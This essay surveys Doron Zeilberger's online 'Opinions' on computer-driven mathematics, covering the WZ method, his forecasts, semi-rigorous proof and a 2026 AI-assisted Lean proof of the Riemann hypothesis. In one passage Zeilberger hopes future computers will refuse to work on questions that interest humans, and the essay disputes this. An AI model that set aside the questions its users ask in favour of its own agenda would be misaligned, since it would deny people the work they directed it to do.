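# Doron Zeilberger's "Opinions": three decades of essays arguing that computers should do mathematics

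## Who Zeilberger is and what the Opinions are

Doron Zeilberger is a mathematician at Rutgers University who works in combinatorics, the study of how to count and arrange finite collections of things. Since the mid-1990s he has posted short numbered essays, which he calls Opinions, on his personal web page. He argues in them that computers will outdo human mathematicians and that his colleagues overvalue rigorous proof, which establishes a result with certainty by logical steps from accepted assumptions. He also finds the profession snobbish and badly run. By June 2026 he had reached Opinion 196.

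Doron Zeilberger's Opinions carry some authority because, before he began the series, he had helped make a whole class of problems in his own field solvable by computer. Born in Haifa in 1950, he took his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in 1976, taught at Drexel and Temple universities in Philadelphia, and moved to Rutgers in 2001. The *Curriculum Vitae of Doron Zeilberger* lists the American Mathematical Society's Leroy P. Steele Prize, which he shared with Herbert Wilf in 1998 for "seminal contributions to research", and the Euler Medal of 2004. It also lists several prizes of fifty dollars, and one of ten bottles of wine, from colleagues who wanted a particular problem solved. He gave the first proof of the alternating sign matrix conjecture, a formula for the number of square grids of 0s, 1s and −1s in which the entries in every row and column sum to 1 and the nonzero entries alternate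 in sign.

Zeilberger did much of his early work by hand. His first grant from the US National Science Foundation, in 1984, was for "Proving Identities by Combinatorial Methods", and the one he won twenty years later was for "Automating Combinatorics".

### The WZ method and Shalosh B. Ekhad

The work with Wilf explains the change. Combinatorics is full of identities, equations that hold for every whole number n. A simple one concerns the binomial coefficient C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k things out of n:

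C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,n) = 2^n

A person can prove this with the simple idea that both sides count all the selections from n things, with the left side grouping them by size. Harder identities need harder ideas, and for a long time each tended to need its own. In 1990 Wilf and Zeilberger published a procedure, now called the WZ method, that replaces the idea with a search a computer can do.

It begins by dividing through by the right-hand side, so that the claim becomes "this sum equals 1". Here that means setting F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2^n. The computer then looks for a companion expression G(n,k) that satisfies

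F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k)

For this identity the companion is G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1)/2^(n+1). With n = 3, and every entry in sixteenths, the two sides come out as follows:

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(4,k) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| F(3,k) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| F(4,k) − F(3,k) | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| G(3,k) | 0 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| G(3,k+1) | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
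| G(3,k+1) − G(3,k) | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When we sum the equation over all k, each value of G on the right appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends, which are both zero. The left side therefore also sums to zero, so the sum of F(n+1,k) over k equals the sum of F(n,k) over k. At n = 0 this sum is the single term C(0,0)/1 = 1, so it is 1 for every n, and multiplying by 2^n gives the identity.

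The computer does the hard part, which is finding G, and a person only has to check it. The program prints a certificate, the ratio G(n,k)/F(n,k), which here is −k/(2(n−k+1)), a fraction of polynomials. Dividing the equation for F and G by F(n,k) turns both sides into such fractions, and each simplifies to (2k−n−1)/(2(n−k+1)). A student can confirm that in a minute without knowing how the computer found G, or why the identity is true in any deeper sense.

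The search is based on an older procedure, Gosper's algorithm. Given a term that depends on k, it looks for an expression whose successive differences produce that term. It works on hypergeometric terms, meaning that the ratio of each term to the one before is one polynomial divided by another. Zeilberger's algorithm handles sums for which no such expression exists, by finding an equation that links the values of the sum at several successive n. Both algorithms are now standard tools. They are built into Maple, a commercial computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly), and Maxima's *Package zeilberger*, by Fabrizio Caruso, is a free version.

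Zeilberger lists the computer as a co-author because of this division of labour. If a colleague had found G, the colleague's name would be on the paper. The computer's name is Shalosh B. Ekhad. *Shalosh* and *ekhad* are Hebrew for "three" and "one", and the full name translates 3B1, the model name of an AT&T machine that Zeilberger used. He kept the name after he stopped using that machine, and some of the papers on his website list Ekhad as the only author. Ekhad also appears in the Opinions. Opinion 105 is an interview with it, and in *Opinion 5* (1995) Zeilberger described a proof that could be handed to a machine as "Shaloshable". On *Favorite Links of Doron Zeilberger* he calls Ekhad "my beloved servant". By *Opinion 196* (2026) he was writing of "our much cognitively-superior silicon masters".

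### The series

Opinion 1 has no date of writing, but *Opinion 2* (1995) is dated 2 May 1995, so the series probably began that spring or a little earlier, about two years after Zeilberger had argued in an article for a "semi-rigorous" mathematics. *Opinion 0* (1967), which he added later, is a letter he sent at seventeen to an Israeli youth magazine. The magazine printed it on 25 July 1967, and he translated and posted it exactly 42 years later. In it he answered, by name, a columnist who had blamed gifted pupils for failing at school. Zeilberger blamed the schools, defended the "half and quarter Einsteins" whom they drive out, and told the columnist that his articles smelled of "academic snobbery". The columnist replied in print, and Zeilberger links to the reply.

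The number of Opinions he writes varies from year to year. The index page, *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger*, lists twelve new essays for 2009 and three for 2025. *Opinion 195* is dated 14 April 2026, and Opinion 196 is dated 15 June 2026.

Zeilberger tends to put his whole thesis in the title, so a reader can get the gist of many Opinions from the index alone. The early titles are short, such as "Organized Mathematics=Organized Crime" (Opinion 8). Later ones can run to several lines and name the people he is arguing with. In the title of Opinion 47, Zeilberger asks Sir Michael Atiyah whether he has ever heard of the computer. He sometimes withholds a name, as in the title of Opinion 147, where "NameRemoved" replaces an editor's name. In Opinion 195 he writes that the editor he is attacking "will remain nameless", but two puns in capital letters in the title give the editor's surname and first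 name.

Alongside the polemics, Zeilberger wrote obituaries of Wilf, of the Russian mathematician Israel Gelfand and of the French combinatorialist Philippe Flajolet. He also wrote birthday tributes, lists of advice for young and middle-aged mathematicians, and many book reviews, most of them enthusiastic.

He also adds notes to essays after posting them, usually dated. *Opinion 68* (2005) attacks the idea of infinity. In 2008 he added a note praising a fellow "infinity-debunker", Wolfgang Mueckenheim, and in March 2011 he added another recommending Mueckenheim's book. Five months later he clarified that the endorsement was "purely philosophical" and that he had no interest in checking the book's technical claims. He posts readers' letters too, including hostile ones. A friendlier one, *Feedback from Lucas Wiman*, came from a student who had always assumed that Zeilberger exaggerated topologists'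 contempt for combinatorics, and who then heard a professor dismiss both combinatorics and number theory as heaps of special cases. Zeilberger took down Opinion 109, dated 1 April 2010, at the request of the Israeli combinatorialist Gil Kalai, who thought it unjust, but the index still lists its number and the reason for its removal.

Zeilberger writes as if he were talking fast, with capitals and exclamation marks for emphasis. He often compares science and mathematics to religion. In Opinion 11 (1996) he wrote that scientists had partly replaced the traditional God with another, "Absolute Truth", and in the title of Opinion 113 he calls mathematics a religion with "too Many Sects". When he writes about journals, he draws on politics. Opinion 61 adapts the *Communist Manifesto* to tell people whose papers were rejected that they have nothing to lose but their "Anger", and in the title of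 Opinion 153 he compares editors who reject papers unread to swimming pool managers who turn people away because of their race.

Zeilberger often insults people and then softens the insult. *Opinion 2* attacks those who look down on applied mathematics, chiefly G. H. Hardy and Paul Halmos. Its title calls such people bad mathematicians, and its first lines deny that they are mathematicians at all. In the last paragraph, Zeilberger calls Hardy "still a great mathematician" and Halmos a good one who "just sometimes says nonsense". Sixteen years later, in *Opinion 118* (2011), he told the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb that pure mathematics has its "empty suits", but immediately added that "'empty' is a bit too strong".

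He often criticizes himself, too. In a September 1998 essay, Zeilberger (1998) recalled attending a lecture by specialists in a fancier field and feeling superior because their theorem looked like one that combinatorialists already had. The assumptions turned out to be slightly different. He expected to close the gap in five minutes, but it took him and Dominique Foata two years and twenty pages. He added that God had since punished him "seven-fold" for being a wise guy.

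Some of these jokes matter for judging the arguments. In Opinion 1, *Topology*, Zeilberger predicted that combinatorics and high-school algebra would absorb a celebrated advance in topology that had come out of quantum physics, while admitting that he knew the language of neither topology nor physics. Thirty-one years later, in Opinion 196, he called most of mainstream pure mathematics "utterly meaningless" and admitted that he did not understand his main example, the Langlands program. He has first-hand experience of a machine taking over a subject, but that subject is the summation of hypergeometric terms. He extrapolates from that experience when he judges distant fields, and he makes little effort to hide it.

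### Hoaxes and convictions

Of the essays up to December 2025, 21 are dated 1 April, including the one that Zeilberger removed. He wrote at least one every year from 2007 to 2020. On eight of the 21 he put an exclamation mark in brackets after the date, as a hint that they were jokes. In Opinion 98 he tells the "cautionary tale" of how he claims to have recently proved that P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the title of Opinion 76, which is dated December, he says instead that P and NP differ and that humans will never prove it unaided. In the title of Opinion 123 he shames a leading journal for rejecting a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. In Opinion 192 he salutes a presidential order making the mile 1618.034 metres long, a thousand times the golden ratio.

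Some of the April Fools' Opinions would be hard to identify without their dates. In Opinion 121, five weeks before the Fermat hoax, Zeilberger complained in earnest that three journals had rejected a "non-rigorous" but, in his view, absolutely certain disproof of an old conjecture. The hoax opens with "Shame on you", which he also says in earnest to the editors in Opinion 195. One April he congratulated a White House committee on banning fractions from schools (Opinion 150), but Opinion 14, which has no April date, calls for dropping zero from the elementary curriculum. The magazine *Math Horizons* also published an April Fools' piece, which quoted, "or rather misquoted", the computer Ekhad at length. Opinion 80 is Ekhad's complaint about it.

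So readers have had to guess, and once, with Opinion 68, they did so in public. David Hilbert had said that no one would expel mathematicians from the paradise that Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, had created for them. Zeilberger announced that he was leaving voluntarily. He decided this after a talk by Jacob Fox, then an undergraduate, about colouring the points of the plane. As Zeilberger remembered it, the answer to Fox's question was 3 or 4, depending on which axioms of set theory one adopts. Zeilberger concluded that the question had never meant anything, because it was about an infinite plane and he considered infinity more fictional than "white unicorns". He promised to stay on speaking terms with believers in infinity, as he did with meat-eaters, including the one he had married.

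Someone on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, a forum for logicians and philosophers, linked to the essay and asked, "Is it ironic? Or serious?" Mitch Harris (2005), in *Latest from Doron Zeilberger*, answered, "Yes? You forgot sarcastic." Harris wrote that the essays "are not intended to be well-reasoned arguments (except when they are)" and advised reading the other Opinions for their flavour without taking any of them too strictly. Harris cautioned, for example, against inferring from this one that Zeilberger formally denied the existence of infinity.

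In *Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 68*, the logician Dana Scott (2005) told Zeilberger, "You are overreacting again!" Scott pointed out that Paul Erdős and Shizuo Kakutani had tied a similar colouring question to the axioms of set theory in 1943, and argued that such results should no longer be shocking sixty years later. His more serious objection was to Zeilberger's proposal of finite combinatorics as the better paradise. Harvey Friedman had found statements of finite combinatorics that, on Scott's account, mathematicians can prove only by assuming enormous infinite sets, so retreating to finite combinatorics would not avoid the infinite. Zeilberger posted the letter beneath his essay.

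Scott had read him correctly. In *Opinion 108* (2010) Zeilberger reprinted what he had told viewers of the BBC programme *Horizon* about infinity: "I always found something repulsive about it." In 2025 he was an invited speaker at a Columbia University conference on ultrafinitism, the belief that the mathematical universe, like the physical one, is finite. He has held this position for twenty years and defended it outside his own website, so it is not an April Fools' joke. Still, he does not mean every sentence in its favour literally. He has admitted making one of his forecasts about computers for effect. In 1999, after a journal had rejected Opinion 36, he explained that his view was milder than the essay's, and that he considered proving theorems oneself and programming computers to prove them equally worthwhile.

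On infinity, too, Zeilberger asks for less change in practice than his rhetoric suggests. When an interviewer asked for an example in June 2026, he took the derivative of x² (Zeilberger, 2026, *Ultrafinitism*). In the textbook method, a small quantity h shrinks to zero, which gives 2x. Zeilberger makes h the smallest distance there is, never zero, and gets 2x + h. He then adds that h is so tiny that one can replace it by 0 "for all applications". He would leave the textbooks as they are, except for a footnote saying that infinity is only a symbol.

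## The claim that computers will replace human mathematicians

Opinion 36, which Zeilberger wrote in March 1999, is his fullest argument that mathematicians should hand their work over to computers. He begins with Levi ben Gerson, a rabbi whose Hebrew textbook of 1321 contains about fifty theorems with complete proofs. Levi needed about half a page to prove that (a+b)c = ac + bc, and a page and a half to prove that

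(a−b)c + a(b−c) = b(a−c)

A pupil today multiplies out the left side, cancels ac against −ac, and finishes in one line. Levi understood the concepts and even used dotted Hebrew letters as symbols, but he reasoned mostly in words and repeated the same arguments for each theorem. About three centuries passed before mathematicians made manipulating symbols routine.

Zeilberger thinks mathematicians today are in Levi's position. They write their proofs in slightly modified everyday speech, and he expected computer algebra to make their theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem, as routine as Levi's. He told his colleagues to stop proving theorems and start programming what they knew into Maple or a similar system. He thought computers would eventually work out all of human mathematics without this help, but a head start would determine whether his own generation lived to see a proof of the Riemann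 hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He said those addicted to proving could keep doing it for exercise, just as he jogged although he owned a car.

Zeilberger's model was RENE, his Maple package for plane geometry. Morley's theorem says that if we divide each angle of a triangle into three equal parts, the two dividing lines nearest each side meet at a point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle. Descartes's coordinates turn this into an algebraic statement, which RENE proves in a few seconds from one command. The mathematician Alain Connes had just found a new three-page proof. Zeilberger thought it beautiful, but asked whether anyone could imagine Connes writing a paper to prove that 21 × 31 = 651.

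In *Opinion 72* (2006) he added a reason why computers should get further than people. A proof written for people has to move in steps small enough for a person to grasp. A computer can take larger steps, so it can reach places that people will never reach "with their naked brains". He concluded that a piece of human mathematics matters only if it contains a method that someone can generalize and teach to a computer. By that standard he ranked a Maple program by Vince Vatter, which solves infinitely many counting problems, above a paper by Mireille Bousquet-Mélou and a co-author that solves one. Zeilberger admitted that Vatter's program could not solve that problem, but he was willing to bet that someone could extend it to do so. He argued that the experience of making such extensions would "sooner or later" lead to programs that prove the Riemann hypothesis.

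The argument is weakest where it moves from these examples to the whole of mathematics. In a reply that Zeilberger posted in *Responses to Opinion 36* (1999), the combinatorialist Ira Gessel singled out the claim that computers will soon prove, faster and better, everything that people can prove today. Gessel wrote that he believed the claim was false and that Zeilberger had given "no justification" for it. Marko Petkovšek, who had worked with Wilf and Zeilberger on the WZ method, liked the Opinion enough to post it on his office door, but wanted "more hard evidence". He wrote that the existing methods covered only a tiny part of mathematics, and he wondered whether anyone could build a theorem-producing machine even for graph theory, the largest area of combinatorics. Both were right about the evidence available in 1999. The WZ method works because a large family of identities reduces to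 the same kind of search, and Zeilberger gave no reason to think that number theory does.

George Andrews, an expert on the same identities, had objected on different grounds a few years earlier. He had been comparing the WZ method with a technique of Johann Friedrich Pfaff's that had gone unused for 200 years. He and Zeilberger traded results, and each exchange taught them something about the subject. Andrews concluded that people had put a great deal of thought into directing the computers, and that "nowhere in all this did computers do it on their own". Zeilberger later conceded the same about the best-known computer proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, but he regarded this as temporary.

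In Opinion 37, within six weeks of forecasting full automation, Zeilberger admitted that he had made the forecast "just for dramatic effect." He wrote that computers might well do all of mathematics one day, but that he had wanted to get his colleagues moving, since 99 percent of them could not write a serious program. His real advice, for the short run, was to make known mathematics routine, find new mathematics that is not routine yet, and repeat. His reason, which does not depend on any forecast, was that a computer needs a precise explanation, so a person who programs a subject has to understand it.

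The retreat did not last. That spring, when the mathematician Greg Kuperberg described Zeilberger's basic thesis as the claim that computers are replacing mathematicians, Zeilberger answered that this claim was "obvious" and that his thesis was about working habits. By 2009 he was again predicting that computers would replace mathematicians.

### Human supremacy

In *Opinion 100* (2009), Zeilberger compares the belief that people will always be better at mathematics than machines to racism and sexism. He calls it human supremacy and says it is the only superiority complex that polite society still allows. He writes that whether the belief is true "is still an open question" but that all the supposed proofs of it are wrong, and he argues against two of its well-known defenders.

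The physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human understanding must go beyond anything a machine does. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. Penrose argues that people can see the truth of such statements anyway. Zeilberger calls this "mystical nonsense". In his reading, Gödel showed that infinity does not exist, and the statements that logicians call undecidable are meaningless, so there is no truth in them for a person to see. This reply will persuade only readers who already share his view of infinity. A more ordinary reply, which he does not use, is that a person can be sure of Gödel's unprovable statement only by being sure that the axioms are consistent, so Penrose would have to show that people know their own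 reasoning is consistent.

Zeilberger does better with Penrose's second example, a chess position that the best programs misjudged and a human beginner could solve at a glance. Those programs failed, he says, because they worked through positions one at a time. He compares this to asking a computer to multiply two numbers too big for its memory, 1 less and 1 more than a huge power of two. The computer cannot multiply them digit by digit, but if it treats the power as a symbol a, it can use (a−1)(a+1) = a²−1 and answer at once. One of his former students was already teaching computers to reason about chess on boards of any size.

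Zeilberger also disagrees with the computer scientist Avi Wigderson, who likes to explain the P versus NP problem as the question "Can (human) creativity be automated?" In Zeilberger's version of Wigderson's illustration, if P and NP differ, a computer can verify Hercule Poirot's proof that Smith murdered Brown but could never find the proof on its own in a reasonable time. Zeilberger sees no connection between P versus NP and whether creativity can be automated. He says that detectives and mathematicians use rules of thumb, and that people will soon teach these to computers, which will then use them better.

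Zeilberger had dismissed the same argument in an earlier Opinion. In *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP*, the computer scientist Luca Trevisan (2006) replied that Zeilberger had misunderstood it, though he agreed that algorithms would eventually outdo human mathematicians. Trevisan read the argument as saying that creating something good seems to take much more work than appreciating it, for people and algorithms alike. If that is right, P versus NP gives people no advantage over computers, and Wigderson's question does not undermine Zeilberger's forecast. Zeilberger comes close to saying this when he lists problems that he thinks neither people nor computers will be able to solve, such as counting the 100-by-100 Latin squares, grids in which each row and column contains every symbol exactly once.

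Zeilberger limits the forecast in Opinion 100 to mathematics. He says he has no view about other human activities, and allows that people may always be better at gossip. Kuperberg had questioned in 1999 whether anyone could limit the forecast that way. He suspected that by the time computers make mathematicians obsolete, "all human activity will be superfluous and human history will end". Zeilberger called this "very math-centric". He answered that mathematics is only slightly more general than chess, and that nobody had to commit suicide because the computer Deep Blue could beat everyone at chess.

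The comparison with chess was reasonable when the best mathematical software did one kind of task, but it is less comforting now. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the AI models that prove theorems in 2026 also write software and answer medical questions. After one of them helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made a narrower version of Kuperberg's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should carry over to anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI.

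### The forecasts

Zeilberger wrote *Opinion 149* (2016) a week after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. As a teenager he had read a 1964 book by the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, which said that a machine might one day beat the world champion at checkers but never at chess. Computers had since beaten champions at chess and then Go, and Zeilberger expected mathematics to be next. He argued that modern pure mathematics is also a game, in which people compete to give rigorous proofs. His example was a $10,000 prize for a better estimate of how large the gaps between primes can be. He admired the winners as athletes but compared their advance to taking a second off the record for running a mile, which even a slow car can beat.

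He has put a date on the takeover, or something like one, at least four times:

| Written | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Opinion 36 | Computers will no longer need mathematicians in "roughly, fifty years" |
| June 2009 | Opinion 100 | Computers will completely surpass people in mathematics in two hundred years |
| March 2016 | Opinion 149 | Computers will need people for fifty years, "but perhaps much sooner" |
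| June 2026 | Opinion 196 | "Very soon", people will do mathematics only for fun, except for the top fifty "math grandmasters" |

These forecasts describe somewhat different events, since a computer might need no help from people long before it surpassed them completely. But Zeilberger made the longest estimate ten years after the first, and he does not explain why he quadrupled the figure or why he later went back to fifty. The numbers seem to reflect his mood more than a calculation, though he consistently predicts that computers will replace human mathematicians.

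The comparison with games is a better argument than the dates. A program can improve at Go by playing millions of games because the rules determine who has won. Proof assistants such as Lean now do something similar for mathematics. They check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, so a program can test whether its proof is correct without a person checking it. The comparison is incomplete, though, because somebody has to decide which theorem to prove, whereas the rules of Go set the goal.

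### The Riemann hypothesis

Zeilberger hoped his generation would see the Riemann hypothesis solved, and it was, in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the primes are about as evenly spread as they could be. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, pictures it by supposing that each whole number x greater than 1 has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under this assumption by no more than roughly √n.

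Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model, along with the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which covers primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Alpöge had planned since his student days to attempt the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, he saw how to combine two ideas in a simple test case and guided Claude to the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

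Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the step that Alpöge found most surprising. Stepanov's older method proves a similar statement in another setting by using polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude's idea was to imitate these repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry one highly symmetric function to another, whose length grows like the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

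He released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, and two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, also checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

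In his announcement Alpöge also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered too unreadable to post. Three days later he said this had been a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages, while the Taiwanese *Liberty Times* (2026) reported Alpöge as saying that he had not made the number up. Adrien (2026), in *Hypothèse de Riemann*, points out that the joke did not affect the Lean proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein checked that too, and it passed. Nobody can yet explain the proof from end to end. In 1999 the mathematician Michael Larsen told Zeilberger that an AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis in a way too difficult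 for people to understand, and that this would bother him.

Zeilberger did well on timing. The proof came 27 years after Opinion 36, when he was in his seventies, and others had expected it to take longer. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement, although some forecasters had probably not updated their estimates.

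The proof is weaker evidence that computers no longer need people. In *Quanta Magazine*'s *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes observed that the proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI, so Andrews's description of computers under human direction still fits it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Kakaes's contrast between the proof and the 377 results that OpenAI, another AI company, had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Andrews's description does not fit most of those results, so they are a better answer to him and Gessel than the more famous proof is.

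Zeilberger was mostly wrong about how computers would come to do mathematics. He expected mathematicians to program their knowledge into Maple, one subject at a time. Claude, a language model, learned most of its mathematics from text that people had written for one another, including the long-winded proofs that Zeilberger makes fun of in Opinion 36. People did translate a good deal of mathematics into a formal language by hand, but they used Lean, and without that work the volunteers could not have checked the proof in a day.

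Andrej Bauer's 1999 reply, in *Responses to Opinion 36*, came closer to what happened. He agreed that computers would need a large store of mathematical knowledge, but thought that entering it into Maple or Mathematica was a waste of time. He wrote that mathematicians did not yet have a good language for the job. He expected the right tools in two or three decades, mainly from theoretical computer scientists, and gave the example of a group at Cornell that was building an early proof assistant.

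The mathematics in the proof is also awkward for Zeilberger. Theta lifts belong to the theory of automorphic forms, which is central to the Langlands program, and he had dismissed that program as boring five months earlier. In the same Opinion, he complained that mathematicians were using Lean and language models to pursue their old agenda of lemmas and theorems. In Opinion 72 he had called most human mathematics "completely useless" because nobody could teach it to a computer, but computers have now been taught a great deal of number theory.

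### Who chooses the problems

In Opinion 196, Zeilberger hopes that computers will "refuse to waste their time proving statements of interest to humans", which would end their contest with people. He expects them to see that anything they can prove with certainty is trivial, and to look for deeper truths that nobody can fully prove. In 2009 he had wanted people to train computers to prove conjectures that people had chosen, such as the Riemann hypothesis and other famous problems.

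Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts much of the forecast but takes the opposite view of human interests. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he grants that machines can now produce valid proofs in large numbers. A hard proof used to show that a problem had been worth the effort, so mathematicians could avoid arguing about what was important. Now they have to argue about it openly. Critics accuse them of moving the goalposts whenever AI catches up, and Braverman replies that this is their job. He writes that if someone invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsed by dinner, nobody would blame the appraisers for changing their valuations. He also writes that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", though people can use AI to explore and judge questions.

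Braverman has the stronger argument, though it does not rule out computers developing mathematical interests of their own, which Zeilberger could welcome. But Zeilberger also needs those interests to be wiser than ours. That requires a standard of depth that does not depend on anyone's interests, and he offers only the phrase "in the eyes of God". Without such a standard, a computer that ignored human questions would just be working on different ones, and people would have no particular reason to follow it. Claude worked on a human question, the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge had cared about it since childhood.

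## The argument over rigorous proof and human understanding

About two years before he began the Opinions, Zeilberger predicted that mathematicians would stop insisting on certainty because it would cost too much. His article *Theorems for a Price* (1993) includes an imaginary abstract from around 2100, in which mathematicians report that the Goldbach conjecture is true with probability greater than 0.99999 and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Zeilberger expected many theorems to have prices like this. A theorem that relied on two others would cost the sum of their prices, and eventually people would stop keeping track.

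He calls this semi-rigorous mathematics. In *Opinion 141* he explains that a proof is semi-rigorous when we know a full proof exists but neither we nor our computers can find it. He distinguishes this from non-rigorous evidence, which is only heuristic or empirical.

A polynomial shows why near-certainty can be so cheap. Suppose someone claims that two complicated expressions are always equal, and that subtracting one from the other gives a polynomial in x of degree at most 1,000. If the claim is false, the polynomial is not zero everywhere, so it has at most 1,000 roots. Now pick a whole number at random from 1 to 1,000,000. The chance of hitting a root is at most 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that ten independent picks all hit roots is at most

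(1/1,000)^10 = 10^−30

So if the expressions agree at all ten numbers, either the claim is true or something almost impossibly unlikely has happened. Agreement at 1,001 different numbers would prove the claim, because the polynomial cannot have that many roots, but this takes about a hundred times as much work. Sometimes a full proof takes little work. Metanexus' *As Math Grows More Complex, Will Computers Reign?* describes how Ekhad confirmed a formula for the number of triangles with whole-number sides and a given perimeter. It did 37 calculations in less than a second, and 37 matching values are enough to prove a formula of that type.

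Zeilberger's own example was the WZ method. To find the companion expression G, the computer has to solve a large system of linear equations whose coefficients contain n, which is slow. Replacing n with a particular number makes the system much easier to solve. The system has more equations than unknowns, so it is unlikely to have a solution by accident. Zeilberger thought that once the computer had found solutions for a few values of n, paying for certainty was a waste of money unless the identity implied the Riemann hypothesis.

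We can calculate the figure of 10^−30 only because a theorem limits how often a false identity can pass the test. Nobody has such a theorem for the Goldbach conjecture. However many even numbers a computer checks, a counterexample could lie beyond them, so the checks do not give a probability that the conjecture is true. Zeilberger's imaginary abstract describes the result as proved "in a certain precise sense", but he does not specify that sense.

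### The reception of semi-rigorous proofs

Zeilberger had trouble convincing even people who liked his other work that these proofs were worthwhile. Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger (2011) write in *A Proof Of George Andrews' and David Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* that their earlier "beautiful semi-rigorous proof" of the conjecture, which concerns highly symmetric stacks of cubes, "failed to impress anyone". So they found a full proof, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published.

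Three journals rejected Zeilberger and Drew Sills's non-rigorous disproof of a 45-year-old conjecture by the number theorist Hans Rademacher. Zeilberger lists their reasons in *Opinion 121* (2012). George Andrews, handling it for the *Proceedings*, said it was "only experimental". *Mathematics of Computation* found it interesting but "only computational". *Experimental Mathematics* said that it did not "ring with enduring significance", which Zeilberger took to mean that it was experimental. He proposed that the editors donate to charity as a fine, but his wife talked him out of it. The first two journals were applying the usual standard, but it is odd to apply it when Zeilberger and Sills were open about how rigorous their disproof was. An editor could have published it labeled as non-rigorous and let readers judge the evidence.

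Andrews had opposed the idea since 1994, when he answered the 1993 article with one whose title ended "you've got to be kidding". He wrote that the WZ method had helped him enormously, but that nothing Zeilberger had done with it suggested mathematics was about to become non-rigorous. As evidence, he wrote, Zeilberger would need identities that his computer had discovered, that mattered to mathematics outside the study of identities, and that were too complicated for his algorithm to prove. Andrews also worried that school reformers who already doubted the value of proof would use such articles to support their case.

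Zeilberger replied in *Opinion 10* (1996) by attacking one of Andrews's examples. The series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … adds up to π, but very slowly. After 500,000 terms it is already wrong in the sixth decimal place, yet most of the later digits are right:

| | |
|---|---|
| π | 3.14159**2**6535897932**38**4626433832**7**950288… |
| 500,000 terms | 3.14159**0**6535897932**40**4626433832**6**950288… |

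A computer had revealed this, and Andrews pointed out that it had taken three mathematicians, Jonathan and Peter Borwein and Karl Dilcher, to explain it. Gert Almkvist then told Zeilberger that one line of Maple does essentially the same job in under a second. It expands the error as a series in n, where n is twice the number of terms:

2/n − 2/n³ + 10/n⁵ − …

When n is a million, each correction is a small number divided by a power of ten, so it changes only a digit or two. Zeilberger concluded that computers are as good at explaining facts as at discovering them.

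That answered the example well but did not meet Andrews's conditions. Almkvist's line derives the explanation in full, so it shows a computer making certainty easier to reach, whereas Andrews had asked for a case in which certainty was out of practical reach. The stacks of cubes don't meet his conditions either, since people had made that conjecture and a full proof turned out to be feasible.

### Whether everything provable is trivial

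In the Opinions, Zeilberger went on to make a much stronger claim, that any theorem a human can prove is trivial. Opinion 36 gives a "meta-proof" that Fermat's Last Theorem is trivial, on the grounds that a human proved it and humans have tiny memories and unreliable circuits. Opinion 196 ranks theorems by this standard, calling those that people can prove "utterly trivial" and those that only computers can prove, like the four colour theorem, trivial "but a bit less so". Zeilberger hopes computers will look for deeper truths, which can only ever have probability 1−ε, meaning just short of certainty.

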